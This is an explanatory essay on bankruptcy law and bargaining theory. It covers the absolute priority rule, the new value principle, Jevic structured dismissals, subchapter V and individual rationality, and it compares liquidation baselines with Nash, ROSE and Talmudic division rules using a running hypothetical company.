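The baseline was disputed again in *Case v. Los Angeles Lumber Products Co.* (1939). The company owed its bondholders about $3.8m, and its main asset was a shipyard business worth $830,000. Its plan gave the old shareholders 23 percent of a new company without requiring them to put in any money. Measured by the face value of the new shares, the bondholders would get about 17 cents on the dollar, compared with 22 if they had received the whole business. Holders of nearly 93 percent of the bonds by value had agreed to the plan, while the objectors held only $18,500 of the bonds.

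The trial judge had approved the plan partly because the bondholders would have recovered substantially less from a foreclosure. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Douglas wrote that the foreclosure value had no bearing on whether the plan was fair, and that "submission to coercion" was no substitute for fairness. If it were, the shareholders could charge the bondholders for escaping a foreclosure that would have left the shareholders with nothing.

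Douglas also gave no weight to the shareholders' experience and standing in the community. Nearly any group of owners could make such a claim, and in this case some of those receiving shares had no part in running the business.

In 1939, the holders of that $18,500 could insist on absolute priority despite the vote. Congress took this right away in 1978 by limiting the rule to classes that reject a plan. Today the other bondholders' votes would bind the objectors, leaving them only the best-interests test for protection. The estimate of foreclosure value that Douglas dismissed as irrelevant would be close to the central question in their case.

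### Owners who pay to stay

Douglas still allowed shareholders to receive an interest in the reorganised company if the business needed new money and they contributed an amount, in money or money's worth, reasonably equivalent to what they received. Lawyers call this the new value principle. If the invented company's shareholders pay $50m for shares worth $50m, they are buying in as any outsider could, but if they pay only $30m, they receive the other $20m because they were the previous owners.

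In *Bank of America v. 203 North LaSalle Street Partnership* (1999), the Supreme Court considered how a judge could tell the difference. The partnership owed the bank about $93m on 15 floors of a Chicago office building. The floors were worth $54.5m, which left the bank with an unsecured claim of $38.5m. The partners wanted to keep the property because foreclosure would trigger about $20m in personal taxes.

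The partners' plan offered the bank full payment of its secured claim over time but only about 16 percent of its unsecured claim. The partners would put in $6.125m over five years, worth about $4.1m at the time, and own the whole reorganised business, which nobody else could bid for.

The bank rejected the plan, but cramdown was possible because a class of trade creditors accepted it. They had claims of $90,000, which would be paid in full but without interest. Acceptance by a class that small could make it possible to impose a loss of more than $30m on the bank, so requiring one accepting class can be a weak safeguard.

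The best-interests test was not in dispute either. The bank's loan gave it rights only against the property, and it had an unsecured claim for the shortfall only because of a special rule of Chapter 11. The bank would probably have received nothing on that claim in a liquidation, so absolute priority was its main protection.

The Court ruled for the bank by eight votes to one. Justice David Souter reasoned that an exclusive right to buy a business is valuable in itself, even at a fair price, and that the partners had received it for free because they were the old owners. A judge had found the price adequate, but Souter thought that "the best way to determine value is exposure to a market". The opinion cites Markell's observation that competing bidders tend to raise what creditors receive.

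Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, pointing out that the bank no longer disputed the valuation, that its own expert had come within 3 percent of the judge's figure, and that nobody had asked for an auction. But an accurate valuation of the building would not have shown what the partners were willing to pay. With $20m of taxes at stake, they might have offered far more than $4.1m if forced to outbid the bank.

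The Court did not decide whether the new value principle survived the 1978 Code. It also left open whether a market test requires competing plans or only competing bids. Markell had favoured competing plans, including plans in which creditors use their claims as payment. Paying with claims would help creditors who believe the owners are offering too little but lack the cash to outbid them.

### Jevic and the attempt to avoid a plan

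Absolute priority applies when a judge confirms a plan, so the parties have a reason to end the case without one. Jevic was a trucking company that the private-equity firm Sun Capital had bought with borrowed money. When it failed, its former drivers won a judgment against it for dismissing them without the legally required notice. About $8.3m of that judgment ranked as a priority wage claim, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp*.

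A committee of unsecured creditors sued Sun and one of Jevic's lenders over the buyout. The parties agreed to a settlement that would pay ordinary unsecured creditors but skip the drivers, who had higher priority. Sun was reluctant to fund the drivers, who were suing it separately. A judge could not have confirmed a plan on these terms without the drivers' consent, so the parties asked for a structured dismissal, in which the judge orders payments and then ends the bankruptcy case.

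Foley & Lardner's *Yes, Virginia, there is a Code Priority Scheme* describes this device as a possible way around absolute priority. The bankruptcy judge still approved it, reasoning that without the settlement no one but the secured creditors had a realistic prospect of meaningful payment. An appeals court agreed that such departures were allowed in "rare" cases, but the Supreme Court rejected that exception, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds That Structured Dismissals Cannot Deviate From the Bankruptcy* (2017). The vote was six to two, according to Willamette Law Online's *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp* (2017).

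The drivers, like Boyd and the Los Angeles bondholders, faced the argument that they would have received no more without the deal. The Supreme Court found this insufficient in all three cases. Jevic's lower-ranking creditors could receive money only because of the settlement, and the drivers had priority over them in its distribution.

### Gifts from senior creditors

A senior class may be willing to give part of its own recovery to the shareholders. The creditors in between seem to lose nothing, because the money would otherwise have gone to the seniors.

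In 1978 the Senate committee found this argument persuasive. Its example was a company worth $1.5m that owed $1.2m to senior creditors and $500,000 to junior ones. The seniors would give $100,000 of their share to the shareholders, and the juniors would still get the $300,000 that absolute priority left for them. The committee would have let a judge confirm this plan over the juniors' objection. The final legislative statement rejected the example. Under the enacted rule, a senior class cannot skip a rejecting class to give value to a class below it unless the skipped class is paid in full.

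Lawyers kept looking for exceptions to the absolute priority rule. In *SPM Manufacturing* (1993), a federal appeals court let a secured lender share its own proceeds with ordinary unsecured creditors in a Chapter 7 case, although tax claims ranked ahead of theirs. Companies then argued that senior creditors should also be free to give away part of their recovery under a Chapter 11 plan. Appeals courts refused to allow such gifts to shareholders in *Armstrong World Industries* (2005) and *DBSD North America* (2011).

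Their caution makes sense because a gift can hide a low valuation. Suppose the hypothetical company is worth $100m, but the plan values it at $60m and pays everyone in shares. The bank gives a tenth of the company to the old shareholders.

| Party | Value according to the plan | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | $44m | $73.3m |
| Unsecured creditors | $10m | $16.7m |
| Shareholders | $6m | $10m |

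The bank receives $23.3m more than it is owed, although it appears to give up $6m of its $50m claim. The unsecured creditors get a third of the $50m that an accurate valuation would have given them. The shareholders usually know the business well and might have exposed the low valuation, but the gift gives them a reason to keep quiet. The best-interests test does not prevent this because the unsecured creditors still receive their liquidation value.

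A strict ban on gifts also has a drawback. If the valuation is accurate and the bank wants to pay the shareholders for useful cooperation, a middle class of creditors that votes against the plan can block the arrangement even though it would not harm them. The House committee recognised that the rule would give such creditors "a great deal of leverage".

### Absolute or relative priority

Some scholars object to absolute priority even when the valuation is accurate, because the rule divides the company as if its value on one day were final. The value of the shareholders' stake may depend on what happens later.

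Suppose the invented company is worth $100m today because it has an even chance of being worth $140m or $60m in two years. It owes $130m, ignoring interest. If everyone could wait the two years, the shareholders would get $10m in the good outcome and nothing in the bad one, so their stake is worth $5m on average.

| Party | If worth $140m | If worth $60m | Average | Absolute priority today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
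| Bank | $50m | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| Unsecured creditors | $80m | $10m | $45m | $50m |
| Shareholders | $10m | $0 | $5m | $0 |

By valuing the company now, the court moves $5m from the shareholders to the unsecured creditors. A relative priority rule would preserve the shareholders' chance, for example by giving them an option to buy the company in two years for the $130m it owed. Unsecured creditors can lose in the same way when a company's value only just covers its secured debt.

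The law professor Anthony Casey proposed a similar rule in *The Creditors' Bargain and Option-Preservation Priority in Chapter 11* (2011), and Douglas Baird defended relative priority in *Priority Matters* (2017), arguing that it could make reorganisations cheaper. Under absolute priority, a small change in the valuation can decide whether a class gets something or nothing, which gives the class a strong reason to contest the valuation. An option with a fixed price lets the parties leave some of that disagreement to later events.

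The idea has a long history. In Los Angeles Lumber, the bondholders were to receive preferred shares and the old shareholders common shares, so the bondholders would still have ranked first for dividends and in any later liquidation. The trial judge thought this respected their priority. Douglas held that it did not, because they were entitled to the full value of the business before the shareholders received any of it. (European Union law uses the name "relative priority" for a different rule, under which a rejecting class must do better than the classes below it.)

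Lenders have an interest in absolute priority. In the first plan for the invented company, the $8m for shareholders reduces the unsecured creditors' recovery from 62.5 to 52.5 cents on the dollar. If a loan has a 10 percent chance of ending this way, the expected cost is one cent for every dollar lent. A lender can charge for that in the interest rate, but the rate is harder to set when the shareholders' portion will depend on a future judge's view of how uncertain the business is.

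The value of the shareholders' stake depends on that uncertainty. If the two possible outcomes were $150m and $50m, the company would still be worth $100m on average, but the shareholders' stake would double to $10m. Under relative priority, shareholders would therefore benefit from making the business riskier, or from making it look riskier. Absolute priority creates a different problem, because shareholders who expect to lose everything may delay filing for bankruptcy and gamble with the company's remaining assets.

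The case for relative priority seems strongest when a company files during a temporary slump, since its value may soon recover. It is weaker for a company in long decline, because an option for shareholders would be worth little and would complicate the sale of the business. Both Casey's proposal and Baird's still need a floor, because an option has no guaranteed value.

### How often shareholders are paid anyway

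In practice, shareholders of insolvent companies used to receive something in most large reorganisations. Lawrence Weiss (1990) found departures from absolute priority in 29 of 37 listed companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1979 and 1986. Sreedhar Bharath, Venky Panchapagesan and Ingrid Werner later found that departures in favour of shareholders fell from 75 percent of cases before 1990 to 22 percent between 1991 and 2005, and to just 9 percent from 2000 to 2005.

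Most of these departures were probably lawful because the creditors' classes had accepted them, although researchers often call them violations. The figures measure how often creditors paid shareholders to cooperate. Bharath and colleagues connect the decline to loans that give lenders more control over a bankruptcy and to bonuses that give managers a reason to side with creditors. Both make shareholders' cooperation less important, so shareholders can demand less in return for it.

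Creditors now also compete over rank before bankruptcy starts. Lubben describes transactions in which a struggling company lets some lenders exchange old loans for new ones that rank ahead of those held by other lenders in the same class. In another version, the company moves valuable assets into a new subsidiary, which then borrows against them.

Suppose creditors holding $40m of the invented company's $80m of unsecured claims exchange those claims for loans secured on its property, ranking just behind the bank. In a liquidation they would take the whole $10m left after the bank is paid, so the other unsecured creditors' floor would fall from 12.5 cents on the dollar to zero. In a reorganisation worth $100m, absolute priority would give the newly secured creditors their full $40m and leave $10m for the others, who would get 25 cents on the dollar instead of 62.5.

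A court can undo some such exchanges, particularly if they happened shortly before the bankruptcy. If the exchange stands, though, both the best-interests test and the absolute priority rule enforce the new ranking. Lubben argues that judges are reluctant to investigate these deals because that would mean long litigation, while the parties offer them a settlement that most of those present support.

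### Small businesses

Absolute priority works badly for a business that depends on its owner. A restaurant may be worth very little if the chef who owns it leaves, and a chef who loses the whole business in a reorganisation has little reason to stay. Few such owners can afford to buy back a stake. In *Norwest Bank Worthington v. Ahlers* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a farming couple's promise of future work did not count as a contribution of money or money's worth.

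Congress has made several exceptions to the absolute priority rule. Farmers and individuals on repayment plans can keep property before their creditors receive full payment, as Justice Clarence Thomas noted in LaSalle. In 2005 Congress loosened the rule for individuals in Chapter 11. The broadest exception for businesses is subchapter V of Chapter 11, which took effect in February 2020 and is open to businesses with debts of no more than a few million dollars. According to Lubben, subchapter V accounts for almost half of all Chapter 11 cases.

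Under subchapter V, owners can keep the business even if the unsecured creditors reject the plan and are not paid in full. The company must instead commit its projected disposable income for three years, or up to five if the judge requires it. Disposable income is roughly what remains after the costs of running the business. The judge can confirm the plan even if no impaired class accepts it, but the ban on unfair discrimination and the best-interests test still apply.

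Suppose a bakery owes unsecured creditors $2m and has no other debts. It is worth $900,000 as a business but would pay them only $200,000 in a liquidation. It expects disposable income of $150,000 a year, so a three-year plan would pay the creditors $450,000, worth about $390,000 today at a discount rate of 8 percent. The plan passes the best-interests test, and the owner keeps the bakery. In an ordinary Chapter 11 case, the creditors could have rejected the plan and prevented the owner from keeping any of the $900,000 without paying for it.

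If the expected income were only $60,000 a year, the creditors would get $180,000 over three years. That would satisfy the disposable-income rule if the judge accepted a three-year period, but the plan would fail the best-interests test. The bakery would have to pay more, perhaps by extending the payment period.

The new rule replaces a dispute over the value of the business with one over its income. That is usually cheaper to litigate, but the owner prepares the forecast and gains from a low one. A three-year plan also favors the owner if the bakery will spend those years paying for a new oven and become highly profitable in the fourth, because the owner keeps the later profits. A judge who suspects this can require a five-year plan, which is probably the creditors' best protection above the liquidation floor.

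## Individual rationality and what it leaves undecided

The bakery's owner can keep the business while its creditors still get more than a liquidation would have paid them. Bargaining theorists would call that outcome individually rational, which is a weak condition. Let u_i(x) be the value party i places on an allocation x, and let d_i be the value of what party i gets without a deal. Then x is individually rational if u_i(x) ≥ d_i for every party i.

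In the best-interests test, u_i(x) is the plan's value to creditor i, and d_i is that creditor's Chapter 7 payout. The invented company is worth $100m in operation. If its bank takes $50m, $50m remains for the unsecured creditors and the shareholders. Liquidation would give these two groups (10, 0), in millions of dollars with creditors first, so every split of the $50m from (10, 40) to (50, 0) is individually rational.

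Some definitions of individual rationality exclude ties. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for negotiation by language models, counts a deal as possible only if every party strictly prefers it to walking away. A negotiated deal needs every party's signature, and nobody has a reason to sign for exactly what they would get anyway. A bankruptcy judge can confirm a plan over a creditor's dissent, so a tie is enough to pass the best-interests test.

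The law also takes a creditor's yes vote as proof that the creditor prefers the plan, even if the plan pays less than liquidation would. The suppliers who accepted 5 cents on the dollar because they wanted future orders were better off in their own judgment. For creditors who don't vote yes, a judge has to work out what each would receive under the plan and in liquidation.

### Whose baseline, and whose valuation

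Without bankruptcy law, a creditor who gets no deal can join the race to collect. In the earlier example, ten of the 80 unsecured creditors would win that race. For each of them the real d_i is $1m, so a plan that pays her $125,000 leaves her far worse off. The test leaves out this loss because its baseline is a liquidation in which all 80 share. Using the race as the baseline would require a judge to decide who would have won it, and all 80 creditors would have reason to say that they would.

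The judge also compares estimated market values, but u_i(x) is supposed to be the party's own valuation. A supplier that must meet a payroll next month may prefer $1m in cash to $1.1m in shares, but the test ranks the shares higher. Kordana and Posner (1999), in *A Positive Theory of Chapter 11*, describe a company worth 100 in liquidation and 95 in operation, whose trade creditors would gain another 10 from dealing with it if it survived. Keeping the company open creates more value in total, but banks with identical claims get none of the extra 10 and could use the test to block the plan.

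The law has good reason to accept this crudeness, because if it used each creditor's private valuation, a dissenter could raise her own floor by claiming to dislike shares strongly. Creditors as a group may still know more than the judge. Kordana and Posner calculate that if each of 15 creditors has an independent 60 percent chance of judging correctly whether to keep a company open, a majority will be right about 79 percent of the time. But that assumes creditors vote for what they think is best for everyone, and a creditor who would collect more in a liquidation has a reason to vote for it even if she thinks keeping the company open would be better for everyone.

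Timing matters too, as it did for Yellow's creditors, because the judge measures d_i as of the plan's effective date, after the stay and the costs of the case have affected what a liquidation would pay. If a liquidation would have paid the invented company's unsecured creditors $14m on the day it filed for bankruptcy but only $10m on the effective date, a plan that pays them $11m counts as individually rational.

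The test applies to creditors one at a time. The core, a stronger condition from game theory, also applies to groups. Let v(G) be the most that a group G could secure for its members without anyone else's cooperation. An allocation is in the core if the members of every group G together receive at least v(G).

Suppose the bank and the unsecured creditors could take over the invented company and run it just as well without the old shareholders. Together they could secure the whole $100m, so any plan that gives the shareholders something is outside the core. The unsecured creditors and shareholders could likewise pay off the bank and keep the other $50m, so the bank cannot get more than $50m. The only allocation left gives the bank $50m, the unsecured creditors $50m and the shareholders nothing, as absolute priority also would.

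If the business cannot run without its shareholders, as with a restaurant whose owner is the chef, the bank and the unsecured creditors could together get only the $60m from a liquidation. The core then contains every split from (10, 40) to (50, 0), the same range that the best-interests test allows. The test is therefore much weaker than the core when the owners are replaceable, but in this example it is no weaker when they are indispensable. Class votes give groups some more power, but a group too small to defeat its class's vote is protected only by the minimum that the test guarantees each member.

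### The creditors' bargain

A creditor who would have won the race to collect may ask why the law should hold her to a collective baseline. Thomas Jackson gave the best-known answer in a 1982 article, where he wrote that the law should copy "the agreement one would expect the creditors to form" if they could negotiate in advance (quoted in *Chapter 11's Renegotiation Framework and the Purpose of Corporate Bankruptcy*).

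Edward Janger sets out the premises of Jackson's argument in *The Creditors' Bargain Reconstituted*. Jackson imagines rational creditors bargaining when the company starts. They do not know which creditor they will be if the company fails, an idea borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They also expect that if the company fails, a race to collect will destroy value. Jackson concludes that they would choose a collective procedure that gets the most out of the company while leaving no claimant worse off.

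The argument depends mainly on the premise that creditors don't know who would win the race. If each of the 80 unsecured creditors has the same chance of being among the ten winners, the race pays an average of $125,000, exactly what each would get in a shared liquidation. If each also spends $20,000 on watching the debtor and preparing to sue, the race is worth only $105,000 on average, and it is a gamble. Creditors would then choose the collective procedure even if the business had no going-concern value to save. But a creditor who knows that she will be among the ten expects $980,000 from the race and would refuse the collective procedure.

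To decide who gets what, Jackson and Douglas Baird also started from creditors' rights under state law when the bankruptcy began. They relied on *Butner v. United States* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that bankruptcy should respect state property rights unless some federal interest requires otherwise. *Bankruptcy Minimalism* states the principle that rights should not change merely because someone is in bankruptcy. The bank therefore keeps its first $50m in the imagined liquidation.

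Adler's main objection in *The Creditors’ Bargain Revisited* is that real creditors do not seem to want this bargain. According to Janger, Adler points out that sophisticated lenders often say they would rather opt out of collective bankruptcy. They also put assets into separate companies that a bankruptcy should not reach, and take liens over everything a debtor owns so they can control its sale.

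Janger replies that Jackson never claimed to describe real creditors. Lenders who arrange these protections are trying to fix in advance what position they will hold when the company fails, which creditors in the thought experiment cannot do. Those who prefer to act alone have secured the right to be paid first, or enough power to run the whole process themselves. Adler answers that such advantages cancel out because other creditors charge more for the extra risk. Janger thinks this argument fails if the company can shift the risk onto people who cannot adjust their terms, or if it offers lenders excessively strong remedies to show that it is creditworthy.

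Janger's reply works, but it makes "bargain" a less fitting word. If nothing that actual creditors want can count against the theory, their consent cannot support it either, and only an argument about fairness remains. The theory also differs from the best-interests test in what each creditor receives. Behind the veil, each creditor gains on average, although some will do worse than they would have in the race to collect. The test gives each dissenter a minimum after the company has failed, but that minimum is the payout from a liquidation, which already assumes the race has stopped.

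Janger also doubts the premise about state-law rights. He argues that creditors who did not know their future rank would agree to share in proportion to their claims, unless a different ranking made somebody better off and nobody worse off. Jackson asked in an early article whether secured lending was efficient. In Janger's view, neither Jackson nor his successors ever answered that question, which they could avoid by taking state law as given.

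Accepting state law as the baseline still leaves open how far a secured lender's priority extends. Janger argues that this priority covers the value of the collateral but not the extra value of keeping the business together. Suppose the bank had lent $70m, and the company's property would still raise $60m in a liquidation.

| What the bank's priority covers | Bank | Unsecured creditors |
|---|---|---|
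| The whole business | $70m | $30m |
| Only the $60m of collateral | $64.4m | $35.6m |

In the second row, the bank takes $60m and then shares the $40m surplus with the unsecured creditors. Its claim on the surplus is $10m and theirs is $80m. A liquidation would have paid the bank $60m and the unsecured creditors nothing, so both rows satisfy the best-interests test.

Other critics think the imagined negotiation leaves out too many people. Lubben (2001), in *Some Realism About Reorganization*, quotes Elizabeth Warren's argument that Congress had concerns "broader than the immediate problems of debtors and their identified creditors". Suppose the invented company is the main employer in a small town. The town's shopkeepers would lose from a liquidation, but they have no claims against the company and so no d_i in the inequality. Lubben complains that theorists who care only about efficiency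 tend to deflect this point, by demanding that their opponents justify including such interests or by assigning those interests to other areas of law.

Baird himself later moved away from the theory. In a 2010 article with Robert Rasmussen, he described modern corporate finance as "quite at odds with the standard account of corporate reorganizations".

### Who gets to make the offers

Baird had already described a kind of bankruptcy in which creditors were not racing to seize assets. *A simple noncooperative bargaining model of corporate reorganizations* (1996), which he and Randal Picker first published in 1991, concerns small companies whose manager owns the shares. Often a single lender has security over all the company's assets, for a debt larger than the business is worth. The bankruptcy mainly gives that lender and the manager a setting in which to negotiate.

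A judge still has to supervise the lender and the manager to protect the creditors who are not part of their negotiation. Those creditors should get nothing if the business is worth less than the senior debt. But the lender and the manager cannot be trusted to value the business honestly, because they would divide whatever the other creditors lost.

Kordana and Posner built a related model in which the shareholders make all the offers. In each round they propose a payment, which the creditors accept or refuse. If T rounds pass without agreement, a judge liquidates the company. Waiting one round multiplies the value of any payment by a discount factor δ, slightly below 1.

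The solution works backwards from the end. Liquidation pays the invented company's unsecured creditors $10m. One round earlier, they would accept anything worth at least δ × $10m, because that is the most they could get by refusing. Two rounds earlier they would accept δ² × $10m, and at the start they accept δ^T × $10m. With δ = 0.95 and four rounds, that is $8.1m, and the shareholders keep $41.9m. These amounts are the same whether the creditors' claims total $80m or $800m.

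The $8.1m payment is below the $10m floor, but the best-interests test does not prevent it because the creditors have accepted it, preferring $8.1m today to $10m after four rounds. A creditor who refuses can block a plan that pays too little, but she cannot make the judge liquidate the company immediately, so her veto is worth less than a right to collect the liquidation amount now. If one of the 80 creditors could wait, though, her refusal would force the shareholders either to offer the class the full $10m or to wait as well.

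The result changes if the shareholders' exclusive right to propose a plan ends before the liquidation. Kordana and Posner work out two extreme cases, one in which creditors can then impose a plan that pays them first, and one in which both sides can make offers but nobody can impose a plan. Their formulas give the following results for the invented company if exclusivity ends after two rounds and liquidation would follow after four.

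| Rules of the negotiation | Creditors | Shareholders | Creditors, if waiting costs almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only shareholders make offers | $8.1m | $41.9m | $10m |
| Both sides make offers after round two | $26.6m | $23.4m | $30m |
| Creditors can impose a plan after round two | $45.1m | $4.9m | $50m |

The company and its liquidation value are the same in all three rows. When waiting costs almost nothing, the creditors' share varies from the lowest individually rational value to the highest, depending only on who may propose a plan and who may impose one.

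These results assume that everybody knows what the company is worth. If only the shareholders know, they may delay to prove that it is worth little. Suppose that, after the bank's debt, a strong company is worth $60m in operation and a weak one $30m, and that delay would cost the shareholders a tenth of that value, or $6m and $3m respectively. If convincing creditors that the liquidation value is low saves the shareholders $4m, only the weak company's shareholders gain by waiting. The delay is then credible evidence of weakness, but it destroys $3m. In Kordana and Posner's model, the shareholders bear this whole loss.

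Delay can also help shareholders because the company's value may rise above its debts in the meantime. Relative priority would preserve the same chance for them. In an earlier model, presented in *Bargaining and the Division of Value in Corporate Reorganization*, Lucian Bebchuk and Howard Chang identify three reasons why shareholders can expect something even when creditors are not paid in full.

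Lubben warns against relying on models with only two or three kinds of claimant. Even a holding company can have more than a dozen classes, and one plan he cites had eleven main classes, one of them split into five. More parties mean more possible alliances, so the figures in the table are best read as the ends and middle of a range.

### A floor and a disagreement point

The $30m in the middle row is also the result of John Nash's bargaining theory. In 1950 Nash, a mathematician, proposed that two parties should choose the allocation that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If the unsecured creditors get $U million and the shareholders get $S million, they maximise (U − 10) × (S − 0), subject to U + S = 50. If each side values every extra dollar equally, the product is largest when they split the $40m surplus evenly. The creditors then get $30m, which is their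 original $10m plus $20m, and the shareholders get $20m. Absolute priority gives the creditors all $50m and the shareholders nothing.

If a liquidation would raise $10m more, the disagreement point moves to (20, 0), the surplus shrinks to $30m, and Nash's solution becomes (35, 15). Absolute priority still gives (50, 0), because it depends on what the business is worth in operation and what it owes.

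| Liquidation pays creditors | Individually rational range for creditors | Nash | Absolute priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | $4m to $50m | (27, 23) | (50, 0) |
| $10m | $10m to $50m | (30, 20) | (50, 0) |
| $20m | $20m to $50m | (35, 15) | (50, 0) |

The table uses liquidation value in two ways, as a floor and as a disagreement point. As a floor, it rules out some plans and has no effect on the rest. A plan that pays the creditors $42m passes whether the floor is $4m, $10m or $20m. When liquidation value is the disagreement point, the division starts from it, so any change in it changes the outcome. Each extra dollar that creditors would get in a liquidation gets them another 50 cents in the deal.

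Ray and Vohra (2024) present a theory of bargaining among parties who can form coalitions. Like Nash, they subtract each party's disagreement payoff before multiplying the gains, but they treat what a coalition could obtain on its own only as a constraint. Suppose some coalition could guarantee the invented company's unsecured creditors $25m. Nash's solution of (30, 20) already gives them $30m, so it would not change. If the coalition could guarantee them $35m, the result would move only as far as (35, 15).

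In real cases, liquidation value probably both sets a floor on what claimants receive and affects the deal they reach. *Corporate Bankruptcy Reorganizations*, by Hülya Eraslan, starts by observing that a company whose claimants cannot agree is likely to end in liquidation. It estimates liquidation values by working backwards from the deals that claimants reached. This method would not work if liquidation value were only a floor, because a deal well above the floor would reveal nothing about where the floor was.

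### Threats

A party that gains when the other side's disagreement payoff falls has a reason to lower it. Suppose the invented company's managers act for its shareholders and sign customer contracts that lapse if the company goes into liquidation. The business is still worth $100m in operation, but a liquidation would now leave the unsecured creditors $4m instead of $10m. Nash's solution moves from (30, 20) to (27, 23). The shareholders gain $3m even though no liquidation takes place, and they risk nothing by making the threat because they would get nothing in a liquidation anyway.

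Absolute priority removes that gain as long as the creditors insist on the rule. The best-interests test offers no protection, because the minimum it guarantees creditors falls by the same $6m. That drop matters a great deal to creditors whose plan pays them $9m, but little to those whose plan pays them $42m.

Under absolute priority, the shareholders can instead threaten to make the rule expensive for creditors to enforce. If a contested valuation would cost the business $10m, the creditors' fallback is (40, 0). Splitting the $10m saving evenly gives (45, 5), so the shareholders collect $5m for not fighting. They can ask for more if the judge might make a mistake in their favour. With a one-in-ten chance that the judge values the company at $150m, $20m above its debts, their expected recovery in court is $2m. Baird and Bernstein (2006) use this uncertainty about judges' valuations to explain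 why senior creditors who are entitled to full payment still bargain with those ranked below them. None of these sums depends on the liquidation value, so the customer contracts would not help the shareholders here.

Some theorists have sought bargaining solutions that reward threats less. Several solutions related to Nash's determine what each side deserves from an imagined fight between them. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* explains that each coalition in that fight tries to maximise its own utility minus the other side's, so costing the opponent a dollar is worth as much as gaining one.

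The researcher Alex Appel proposes the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction") as an answer. In the simplest case, one party acts and the other can only pay. The payer offers just enough to match what the first party would get by pursuing its own interests, with nothing extra for refraining from harm. For more general games, Appel calculates what each party could extract by moving at its place in a random order, then averages over all the orders.

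The solution is simpler in a two-party negotiation like the invented company's. Each side starts from the most it could demand without making the other prefer to walk away, and both give up equal amounts. The creditors could demand $50m and the shareholders $40m. Each concedes $20m, which leaves the creditors with $30m and the shareholders with $20m, the same split as in the Nash solution.

The two solutions give different results when disagreement becomes worse for one party without changing what the other could demand. Suppose a liquidation would also cost the shareholders $20m in personal taxes, as the partners in the LaSalle case feared. Nash's disagreement point becomes (10, –20), and the result shifts to (40, 10) because the shareholders have more to lose. Under ROSE, the result stays at (30, 20), because the shareholders could still demand $40m and the creditors could still demand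 at most the whole $50m, provided nobody can make the shareholders put money in.

ROSE does not stop the threat from the customer contracts, though. When the creditors' liquidation payout falls from $10m to $4m, the most that the shareholders can demand rises from $40m to $46m, and ROSE gives (27, 23), just as Nash does. Appel proved that a party gains nothing from being able to destroy the other's payoff if it can do so equally well whatever the other side does. But the contracts hurt creditors only if they refuse a deal, and Appel acknowledges that such conditional threats still benefit the party making them. The benefit is proportional to what that party can extract, not to how much harm it could do. Absolute priority protects creditors better when a company's owners can damage its liquidation value while leaving the business intact.

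### A floor without a counterfactual

All these rules except absolute priority require somebody to estimate what would happen without a deal. Barry O'Neill (1982), and then Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler (1985), studied a simpler "bankruptcy problem" with a floor that needs no such estimate. In this problem, an estate E is too small to pay all the claims c_j on it. Each claimant i has a minimal right to whatever would be left if everyone else were paid in full, or zero if nothing would be left, which is max(0, E − Σ_{j≠i} c_j).

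Suppose three people claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate of 400. The first person's minimal right is zero, because the other two claims add up to 500, which is more than the estate. The second person's is also zero, because the other two claims add up to exactly 400. The third person's is 100, because the other two claims add up to only 300. Nobody else claims that 100, so the others have no ground for objecting if the third person takes it. The remaining 300 is in dispute, and different rules divide it differently.

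| Rule | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal right | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Proportional to claims | 66.7 | 133.3 | 200 |
| Equal payments, up to the full claim | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Equal losses | 33.3 | 133.3 | 233.3 |
| Aumann and Maschler's Talmudic rule | 50 | 125 | 225 |

Aumann and Maschler used the last rule to explain some puzzling estate divisions in the Talmud. When the estate covers at least half of the total claims, as it does here, the claimants bear equal losses, except that nobody loses more than half of their claim.

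All four rules respect the minimal rights, but so does any division that hands out the whole estate and pays nobody more than their claim, because what the others cannot take must go to the remaining claimant. These divisions are exactly the core of the game O'Neill defined, in which a group can secure only what is left after everyone outside it has received their full claim.

The floor is therefore very low when there are many claimants. If the 80 unsecured creditors of the invented company each claim $1m and share $50m, each creditor's minimal right is zero, because the other 79 claims would exhaust the money. The best-interests test guarantees each of them $125,000.

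A floor based on minimal rights has the advantage of depending only on the size of the estate and the claims. Nobody has to estimate the outcome of a sale, a trustee's fees or two more years of lawsuits, and nobody can lower the floor by making a liquidation look worse. The size of the estate is easy to check when it is cash, but a business that will keep operating still needs a valuation. A claimant can also lower another's floor by inventing a debt. If the first claimant raises its claim from 100 to 200 this way, the third claimant's minimal right falls from 100 to zero. Bankruptcy courts can usually deal with an invented debt more easily than with a disputed forecast, because they can ask for evidence such as an invoice.

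## Baselines other than liquidation in British, European and bank-failure law

A floor based on minimal rights needs no forecast of what would happen without a deal. Most insolvency laws do use one, but they differ on what to forecast. Suppose a judge asked what would actually happen to the invented company if its plan failed, instead of assuming a Chapter 7 break-up. A competitor might buy the whole business for $85m, or the company might go six months without a deal, run up more costs and then raise only $54m in a break-up.

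| What the judge assumes without the plan | Net proceeds | Left for unsecured creditors | Supplier's floor on its $8m claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 7 break-up on the effective date | $60m | $10m | $1m |
| Sale of the whole business | $85m | $35m | $3.5m |
| Six months of drift, then a break-up | $54m | $4m | $400,000 |

A plan that pays the supplier $2m leaves it better off than in the first and third rows but much worse off than in the second.

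### What would most likely happen instead

In 2020 the British Parliament added restructuring plans to the Companies Act 2006, as Part 26A. A class accepts a plan if creditors holding 75 percent of the voted claims by value agree, and a judge can impose the plan on a class that rejects it if two conditions are met. Snowden, Zacaroli and Floyd (2025) set these out in *Saipem SpA & Ors v Petrofac Limited & Anor*. First, nobody in the rejecting class may be "any worse off" than in the "relevant alternative", which is whatever the court thinks most likely to happen if it refuses the plan. Second, at least one class with a real financial stake in that alternative must have accepted the plan. The second condition is stricter than the American rule, which was met in the LaSalle case when a class owed $90,000 accepted.

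Unlike the American test, the first condition protects only classes that voted no. If the supplier's class accepts the plan, the supplier must rely on the judge's general discretion, though judges have long been reluctant to approve a deal that pays a creditor less than a winding-up would.

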